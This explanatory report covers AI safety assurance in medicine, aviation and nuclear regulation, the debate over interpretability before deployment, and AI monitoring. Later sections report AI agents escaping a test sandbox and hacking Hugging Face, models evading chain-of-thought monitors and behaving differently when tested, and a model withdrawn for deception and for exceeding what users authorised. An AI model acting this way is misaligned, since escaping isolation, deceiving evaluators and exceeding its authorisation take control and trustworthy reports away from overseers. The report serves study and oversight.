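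Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill. Regular practice without AI is an obvious thing to try, and its drawbacks are easy to estimate from MASAI. If a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and has two radiologists read the mammograms of 1,000 of them without AI, it needs about 920 more readings and can expect to find one or two fewer cancers at screening than if it used AI for everyone.

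A clinic also needs to know whether its radiologists still catch the AI's mistakes. It can learn little from ordinary cases, because cancers with low scores are rare. In MASAI, radiologists found only one cancer for every 5,000 women with a score of 7 or below. The clinic could instead mix in old mammograms with known cancers, give them deliberately low scores, and count how many the radiologists catch. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags.

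In colonoscopy, the AI marks growths on the live video, and the doctor has to act while the camera is inside the patient. Doctors could judge each stretch of bowel without the AI and then examine it again with the AI, but this would make the procedure longer. A quicker safeguard is to switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and track each doctor's detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues also call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and another without it. These trials could distinguish a real loss of skill from a change in patients or workload.

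## What regulators require before AI is used

The MASAI trial could evaluate an AI by counting missed cancers because they are common enough to count. Aircraft and reactor accidents are too rare for that, so regulators also examine how engineers built a system before allowing its use. Their software rules are meant for programs designed by people and are poorly suited to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Aviation regulators have made more progress than nuclear regulators in writing new rules, but the main European proposals were still unfinished in September 2026.

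### Why existing software rules fit neural networks badly

Developers of airliner software follow guidelines called DO-178C. They break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each of those, and test it. Suppose a computer has to turn on a warning light when an aircraft has less than 500 kilograms of fuel. One line of code compares the fuel reading with 500, and the tests try 499, 500 and 501. An inspector can trace the code back to its requirement, or the requirement to its code and tests. If any code serves no requirement, the inspector can spot it, and the developers have to remove or justify it.

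Engineers can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't break that requirement down into requirements for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can link a weight of 0.0173, for example, to the requirement it serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, concludes that "those links are broken" and that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems.

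Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. For the most critical software, developers have to show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. A neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single image can exercise nearly all of its code without showing how it handles other images.

A complete specification would solve much of this, but Adelard (2026), in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a consultants' report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if engineers could specify the right answer for every input, they probably wouldn't need AI. Networks are also harder to repair. A programmer can fix the fuel warning by changing one line, but retraining a network to correct one mistake can change its answers to everything else, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

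The traditional approach has an excellent record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, though this depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe, and neither traceability nor formal proof protects against that kind of mistake.

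### Europe's approach to AI in aviation

EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels according to what is left for people to do:

- Level 0: the AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot.
- Level 2: the AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it.
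- Level 3: the AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA also expects stronger evidence for riskier uses, because a level doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake could do. Bad advice about landing in fog (Level 1) could be far more dangerous than a mistake by a system that sets the cabin temperature by itself (Level 2).

To replace the broken links between requirements and code, EASA wants evidence about the data and the training, which it calls learning assurance. For the runway network, the work might go like this:

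1. Engineers state the conditions in which the network has to work, such as daylight and visibility above five kilometres.
2. They collect images that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. They train the network and record how they did it, so that they can reproduce the result.
4. They measure its errors on the test images, including images with glare or blur.
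5. They install the network on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because adapting it to that hardware can change its answers.
6. They monitor its performance in service.

Covering all the conditions takes a lot of data. Four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six kinds of runway make 120 combinations. A set of 12,000 test images has an average of 100 for each combination. If the system gets all 100 right, the 3/n rule shows only that its error rate for that combination is probably below 3%. If the images came from airports where it never snows, some combinations will have no images.

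EASA's *Concept Paper*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One is for the engineers who develop the system and the people who investigate it after an incident. The other is for users. For example, a pilot might see the network's outline of the runway drawn over the camera image. EASA wants people to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. That takes much less than knowing what every weight does. The paper separately covers how to reduce the risk that remains, for instance when engineers cannot explain the network well enough.

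None of this is binding yet. The *Concept Paper* is early guidance, although companies can use it to prepare an application. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that responds to the EU's AI Act and covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but not yet published when AVweb reported, will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

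### A standard that stops at level C

EASA's framework sets goals, but companies also need an agreed way to meet them. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for this, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on running neural networks in aircraft, regulators will probably accept compliance with the standard as a way of meeting the future rules.

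Aviation software has a level from A to E based on how much harm its failure could do. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones and C for major ones. Slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that the first edition of the standard would allow learned components only at level C or below, where a failure would be major at worst. It also excludes systems that keep learning in service and any training except supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer. It doesn't cover security or human factors.

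The committee explains the cap at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limits of testing are another argument for the cap. The levels set how rigorous development must be, not a failure rate, but a major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Engineers could support that figure with 300,000 flight hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft would accumulate in a year if each flew 3,000 hours. The same fleet would need 100 years to support the limit for hazardous failures. Even the one-year figure assumes that nobody retrains the network in that time, because a new version restarts the count.

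The cap also leaves room for learned components in more critical functions. Under ARP4754, the guidelines for developing whole aircraft systems, a level C component can contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as long as an independent level A component can prevent the catastrophe. A learned runway detector could therefore work alongside a conventional monitor and backup, as in runtime assurance. The safety argument would then depend on whether the detector is independent of the monitor and backup.

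A first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted that month, still lists it as under development.

### The FAA goes project by project

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for AI that stays fixed after training. Whatever the technology, they require equipment to do its job and manufacturers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But the agency has no agreed method for showing that a neural network complies. For now, it uses documents called issue papers to negotiate the evidence needed for each project. It wants companies to begin with less critical uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

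In 2024 the FAA thought that methods shared with other regulators for highly critical systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It treats AI that keeps learning in flight as a research topic. It also wants research into runtime assurance, including why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main controller. The usual answer is that the backup performs worse, but an applicant would have to show that this is the only reason.

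### What nuclear regulators say

Nuclear regulators have mostly published advice. In September 2025 the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers data, human factors, explainability and how to match scrutiny to risk. The document is not binding and does not represent a consensus of member states. The agency's existing safety standards still set the limits.

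In a joint paper published in September 2024, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators consider both how much harm an AI failure could do and how much the AI does without a person. Both are low for a program that searches maintenance records, if staff check what it finds, and high for a neural network that decides when to shut down a reactor. The NRC, the American regulator, has a similar scale in its strategic plan for AI, from giving people insight to full autonomy.

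In Britain, the case for a computer-based safety system has two parts. The developer shows that it followed good practice at every stage, and a separate team then tests and analyses the system. The two parts provide redundancy, but Adelard explains that a neural network makes both harder. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and the second team can often do little more than try inputs and look at the outputs. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, which is too many to test, and a network that is right about two similar images may be wrong about one in between. The difficulty of understanding the network can therefore weaken both checks at once.

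Adelard recommends first assessing the whole system around the AI, including its monitors and operators. This is advice to the regulator, not the regulator's policy. Adelard also notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people may be able to check the AI's output before acting on it. Both Adelard and EASA warn that putting a person in charge is not enough. The person may become what Adelard calls a "liability sink", taking the blame for AI errors they had little chance of noticing.

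### Standards for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international technical report, distinguishes AI used inside a safety system from AI used to develop one. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, can cover it with extra measures, or cannot workably cover it. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would turn this kind of guidance into requirements.

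ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It sets out properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a car's AI poses no unreasonable risk, but gives no specific guidelines for development tools that use AI, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case but no particular design or pass mark, and companies that follow it are expected to keep measuring safety after launch.

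### When engineers have to qualify an AI tool

Aviation has detailed rules for development tools. If a tool replaces or automates a step and nobody verifies its output, engineers have to qualify it, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for its purpose. The rules are stricter for a tool that could insert an error than for one that could only miss an error.

Suppose a programmer makes ten errors and a human review catches nine, leaving one. If an AI checker then examines the code and finds nothing, there is still only one error. But if an AI writes the code instead and makes 50 errors, the same review leaves five. Five would also remain if the company cancelled the human review of the programmer's code and relied on an AI checker that finds half the errors. DO-178C covers all three situations, with tool qualification levels (TQLs) from 1, the strictest, to 5:

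| How engineers use the tool | Level A software | Level C software |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| It looks for errors, and engineers drop other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It looks for errors, and engineers keep their other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is about as demanding as the rules for level A software, so a language model that writes flight code has almost no chance of meeting it. Developers can still use the model if they verify everything it writes. EASA also takes the view that AI tools may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A second language model may not count as independent, because different models often make the same mistakes.

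AI-written proofs suit this rule well, because a small proof checker tests every step and engineers need to qualify only the checker. Hazard analysis suits it less well. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes that analysts review each scenario an LLM suggests, and that the scenarios earn no certification credit. But this review does little to reveal hazards the LLM missed. To verify the list fully, analysts would have to search for hazards separately, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

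### How the demands compare

| | Understanding | Test evidence | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, proposed | Explanations suited to engineers, users and investigators | Representative data, and tests within stated conditions | A workable human role, and measures for the remaining risk |
| ED-324, draft | Requirements for the learned component, but not for each weight | Checks on the data, the model and the final hardware | A clear boundary around the component, and level C at most |
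| FAA | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Less critical uses first |
| UK nuclear practice | Evidence of good practice at every stage | Separate tests and analysis | The whole system, on Adelard's advice |
| UL 4600 | A reasoned safety case | Whatever the case needs, including data after launch | No set design |

### Are the rules too strict or too lenient?

One complaint is that the rules keep useful safety tools out of service. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems. If an AI warning system would prevent two accidents a year, for example, approving it three years late would allow six, and nobody would trace them to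 the delay.

The level C cap probably causes less of this harm than slow progress on standards does. If a warning system fails silently, the crew is often no worse off than without it, so many such systems could fit under the cap. The cap would exclude systems whose false warnings could cause a crash, and that caution seems justified. But a committee that began work in 2019 had not finished a standard for supervised learning seven years later, and it has left reinforcement learning to a second edition.

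The opposite complaint is that the rules would allow systems nobody can explain. Developers could meet EASA's goals or the draft standard with good data, good test results and a clear account of a network's limits, without knowing how it reaches its answers. The AI Now Institute raises a similar objection to AI-written licensing documents, that people would be approving what they don't fully understand. The reply is that regulators already accept some things based on tests, and that the cap and the backups limit the damage. This defence is fair at level C, where tests can support the required failure rate, but much weaker at levels A and B.

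Regulators hope to start with lower-risk uses of AI and move gradually to higher-risk ones. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", and the FAA has the same plan. Experience with drones can teach engineers how neural networks fail and which tests reveal those failures, but even a million flying hours without a failure would not come close to showing that a network meets the limit for catastrophic failures. Regulators will need evidence other than a good operating record before they can approve a neural network at level A without a trusted backup.

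## Whether tools for understanding AI should come before deployment

A regulator who can't rely on operating experience might ask for an explanation of how a neural network works. If engineers could see why a network classifies a runway as clear, they could look for faults before an accident happened. Some researchers argue that tools for understanding AI should exist before anyone deploys powerful AI. Others reply that doctors and engineers have always used things they could not explain, that the tools may never be reliable, and that people will die because of the delay.

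### Four kinds of tool

- Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to uncover the causal mechanisms inside the network, according to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.
- Explanation methods give a reason for a single output. For example, a heat map colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the verdict.
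- Behavioural evaluation tests what a model does. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran their safety tests on each other's public models.
- Mathematical guarantees prove that a system will stay within stated limits, given a description of its surroundings.

Interpreting a neural network is hard because one neuron rarely represents one concept. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activity, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three concepts, so watching it alone reveals little. Researchers call this superposition.

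A common way to untangle it is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity x as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct x from the list. Training minimises

(x − reconstructed x)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ gives a shorter list, which is easier to read but reproduces the original less accurately, so a readable description usually leaves something out.

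In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so this is probably at most 3% of the total. Researchers can also change a feature to see what it does. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced some chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

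### The argument for understanding first

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests cannot rule out very rare failures, because nobody can run them for billions of hours.
2. Copies of an unexplained system may share a hidden fault, and so may different systems that learned from similar data. Adding backups may therefore not help.
3. Deployment is hard to reverse once hospitals and power companies depend on a system, and some kinds of harm are permanent.
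4. Tools that can reveal hidden faults should therefore exist before deployment.

The conclusion also depends on such tools being possible and arriving soon enough to be worth waiting for. Much of the disagreement is about these two points.

Amodei adds that tests can mislead because a model that has learned to deceive people may behave well whenever it is being tested. He compares behavioural testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work, but he did not propose banning deployment until the tools were ready. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so a ban would have lasted until some time between 2030 and 2035. He also thought it was too early to require such scans by law, because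 nobody knew what companies should be required to do.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a firmer position on high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should build models people can follow from the start, not explain opaque ones afterwards. For example, a maintenance model might give a bearing one point for running hot and two for vibrating twice as much as usual, and recommend replacing it at three points. An engineer can check every rule in such a model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. This view is most plausible when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements. Rudin also includes computer vision among her examples, but a single pixel means nothing by itself, so an image model has to learn at least some of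 its concepts.

A more general version of this idea is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He recommended speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that increase it. For AI, this would favour spending more on interpretability even if nobody delays a product. But it isn't always clear which technologies reduce danger, since understanding models better could also help companies build more powerful ones.

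### Guarantees in place of explanations

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for strong evidence before deployment but doesn't require people to understand the AI itself. Its approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that world.

Suppose an AI cools a chemical tank that must stay below 100 °C. In the world model, the tank warms by at most 2 °C a minute and cooling takes up to 3 minutes to work. A verifier can then approve any controller that always starts cooling before the tank exceeds 90 °C, because the tank can reach at most 90 + 2 × 3 = 96 °C. The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI makes its decisions. But if an impurity makes the tank warm by 4 °C a minute, it can reach 102 °C, and the proof provides no way to detect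 this.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety, and to err on the side of caution. Engineers can probably do this for a tank. For an AI that advises millions of people, they would have to define harm mathematically and predict how people will respond to the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. Their argument that testing is weak is more persuasive. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

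In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that companies build a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would help people with research but would not pursue goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail, for instance by estimating the chance that another AI's planned action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Like any other monitor, it would add little protection if it made the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

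### The argument against waiting

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. London thinks it matters more to show that an AI is accurate and reliable in the setting where doctors will use it than to explain how it works. In the MASAI trial, for example, AI reduced the number of readings by radiologists without explaining each score.

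Plausible explanations can also mislead. Doctors used to give some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. In a large trial that began in the 1980s, patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related criticism of AI explanations in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show what the network responded to there, so doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing over explanations of individual decisions. Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but she recommends using a different kind of model.

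In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing useful in over a decade. They cite a study in which a popular kind of heat map barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random numbers, so the map can't have been showing what the network had learned. Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders in 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

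Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a short explanation can be accurate. An advanced model takes up terabytes, and reducing one terabyte to a one-kilobyte paragraph means compressing it by a factor of a billion. This mostly loses the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They would still look inside models, but they prefer to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so they have a stake in which method succeeds.

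Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. If a medical screening AI would save 1,000 lives a year, and a tool that could reveal its hidden faults is five years away, waiting for the tool would lose 5,000 lives. If there is a 1% chance of a serious fault, waiting is worthwhile only if that fault would kill more than 500,000 people before anyone withdrew the AI, which is hard to imagine for a screening program. But if another system has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, 20 times the loss from the same delay. Nobody can measure a probability like 0.1% for something that has never happened, so people who disagree about powerful AI often disagree about a number neither side can check.

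### Could the tools catch a deceptive model?

People who want to understand AI before deploying it have a good answer to the comparison with aspirin. A drug works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it does, the test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability could make powerful AI highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues instead that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will give highly reliable protection against superintelligent AI without a major breakthrough. He accuses people who hold his earlier view of judging behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability.

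One difficulty is that researchers who find no sign of deception in a model may have missed it. Even if they understood 99.9% of a one-terabyte model, a gigabyte would remain unexplained. In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. Others replied that the unwanted behaviour could persist in small errors in the reconstruction, and that existing explanations cover at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they describe.

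Nanda still wants to use interpretability alongside other tests, because it might catch what they miss. A detector would be less likely to do this if researchers trained it only on deception that those tests had already caught. Researchers can also improve behavioural tests, for example by asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or by editing the model's written reasoning so that it concludes it isn't being tested.

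Nanda's team has lowered its ambitions. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda believes the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to work that researchers can test on today's systems.

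Anthropic has tried a good way to evaluate these tools. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. If researchers repeated this with hundreds of faults and gave only half the teams access to the model's internal workings, they could measure how much that access helps. But the result would apply only to faults that people had thought to plant.

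### Steam boilers and other precedents

High-pressure steam engines spread in the early 19th century, decades before physicists had a good theory of heat. Between 1816 and 1848, more than 200 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,500 people. In the 1830s, government-funded experiments on boilers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia helped discredit a popular theory that explosive gas was forming inside them. Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852.

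Both sides can cite this history. Engineers learned why boilers burst partly by using them, and steamboats were very useful in the meantime. But the research was neither expensive nor especially difficult, and it could have started earlier. Inspectors also needed only to know how much pressure a boiler could take and to test it above its working pressure, which didn't require a complete theory of heat.

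Bridges have a similar history. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They use this to argue for theory, but engineers developed some of that theory by studying collapsed bridges.

These precedents are weaker for AI because boilers burst one at a time, while copies of an AI can all fail together. If 10,000 boilers each have a one in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year, about ten will explode every year, which gives investigators plenty to study. If 10,000 copies of an AI have a one in 1,000 chance each year of all failing together, the average is still ten failures a year, but most centuries would have none, and any failure would involve all 10,000 copies. Learning from use would work badly in that case because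 there would be no small accidents to study before the large one.

A shared fault sometimes leaves time to act before every unit fails. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight within three months because of metal fatigue. Every Comet had the weakness, but the aircraft were at different stages of wear, so the authorities had time to ground the rest. Software can fail much faster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines then needed repair by hand.

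How easily a company can reverse a deployment depends on how it releases the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between giving users access to a model through a company's own service and publishing the model for anyone to download. The company can switch off its own service, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

Thalidomide complicates London's use of medicine. Companies sold it as a sedative from 1957 until doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children. In the United States, the official reviewing the drug, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. Her caution prevented a disaster even though she didn't know how the drug caused harm, and researchers identified its main target in the body only in 2010. This supports London's emphasis on evidence, but also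 his opponents' view that a promising product should sometimes wait.

### Monitoring became harder in 2026

The most widely used tool for understanding a language model is its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor, usually another AI, can check this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. This method doesn't require understanding individual neurons, but the text may omit or disguise what is driving the model's behaviour.

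In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a secure OpenAI test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who investigated the attack, said the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one evaluation, telling the model that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write less. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, adds that the model could not yet hide its methods consistently on harder problems. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model's successor two months later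 was better at evading this monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

Simple interpretability tools have become more useful in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces, much like the probes Nanda favours. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, and the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security limit has probably been breached, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts once a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour, so isolation has to limit the damage until somebody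 responds.

### From deployment to training

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any decision to release those agents. A rule covering only deployment would have applied too late, so companies began asking for evidence before continuing training.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines that ask companies to write a safety case before training models with reinforcement learning. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety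 cases and that the responsible approach was to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

A safety case can work without a full explanation of the model. A developer might argue, for example, that three separate barriers keep an agent off the internet, and support this with the results of attempts to break through them. But the company writes the case, chooses the reviewers and benefits if training goes ahead. A veto helps only if managers are willing to use it. There is some sign that OpenAI is willing to hold models back. According to press reports in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised.

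### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure came from people inside the industry. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that his public warning helped bring safety worries into the mainstream. Later that month, researchers including key people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and asked governments to find out quickly how close this was.

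Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
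2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious problem for a strict rule that understanding must come first, because researchers may need dangerous models to develop tools for understanding them. They can study a model without selling it, but the July attack shows that even this has risks.

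Amodei hopes that pacing AI development will gain an extra year or two, and he wants researchers to spend part of that time on interpretability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In 2025 he forecast that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years, so the extra time would probably not be enough. Pacing gives the tools a better chance of being ready but doesn't require developers to delay deployment until they are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how far AI may improve itself.

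A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would raise these limits as confidence in safety methods grows. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. This proposal comes closer than Amodei's to making understanding a condition of progress. However, it relies partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements.

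Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan goes too far or not far enough. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to protect American dominance. Some people suspected Anthropic of marketing itself before going public. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's direction but asks who would judge the risk reports and how to stop companies from gaming them. He also says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

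### Matching the evidence to the danger

A rule that requires stronger safeguards as the danger grows is a middle course between waiting for complete understanding and relying on test results alone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. It also requires them during development if the model could open up entirely new routes. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

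The quality of the backup matters too. The table applies these ideas to some of the uses of AI described in earlier sections and to the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

| Use | Can people undo a serious mistake? | Backup | Evidence that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching maintenance records | Usually | Staff can search in other ways | Measured rates of wrong and missed answers |
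| Choosing which mammograms get a second reader | Not always, but mistakes affect one patient at a time | A radiologist reads every image | A randomised trial, then checks in each clinic |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | No, if it causes a collision | A GPS monitor and brakes | Tests in stated conditions, and proof that the monitor's software is correct |
| Deciding alone when to shut down a reactor | No | None | An explanation or proof that covers the network itself |
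| Training an agent that can break into computers | Perhaps not | Isolation and monitoring, which the agent may defeat | A safety case before training, with independent review |

A good backup reduces how much engineers need to understand because it splits one untestable claim into two testable ones. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and its backup fails once in 10,000 demands. If these failures are independent, an accident happens once in ten million hours. Confirming that rate by testing the combined system would take about 30 million hours without an accident, whereas testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 hours and 30,000 demands.

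Testing each part separately doesn't show that the parts fail independently, so engineers still need to understand what could make both the network and the backup fail, even if they can't explain every weight in the network.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of backup pumps if the pumps fail independently. They can't do the same for monitors on an agent that looks for ways around them, because the agent itself can cause the backup to fail, though adding more monitors may still help. Knowing what the system is trying to do matters much more with such an agent, and the available tools cannot yet establish that reliably.
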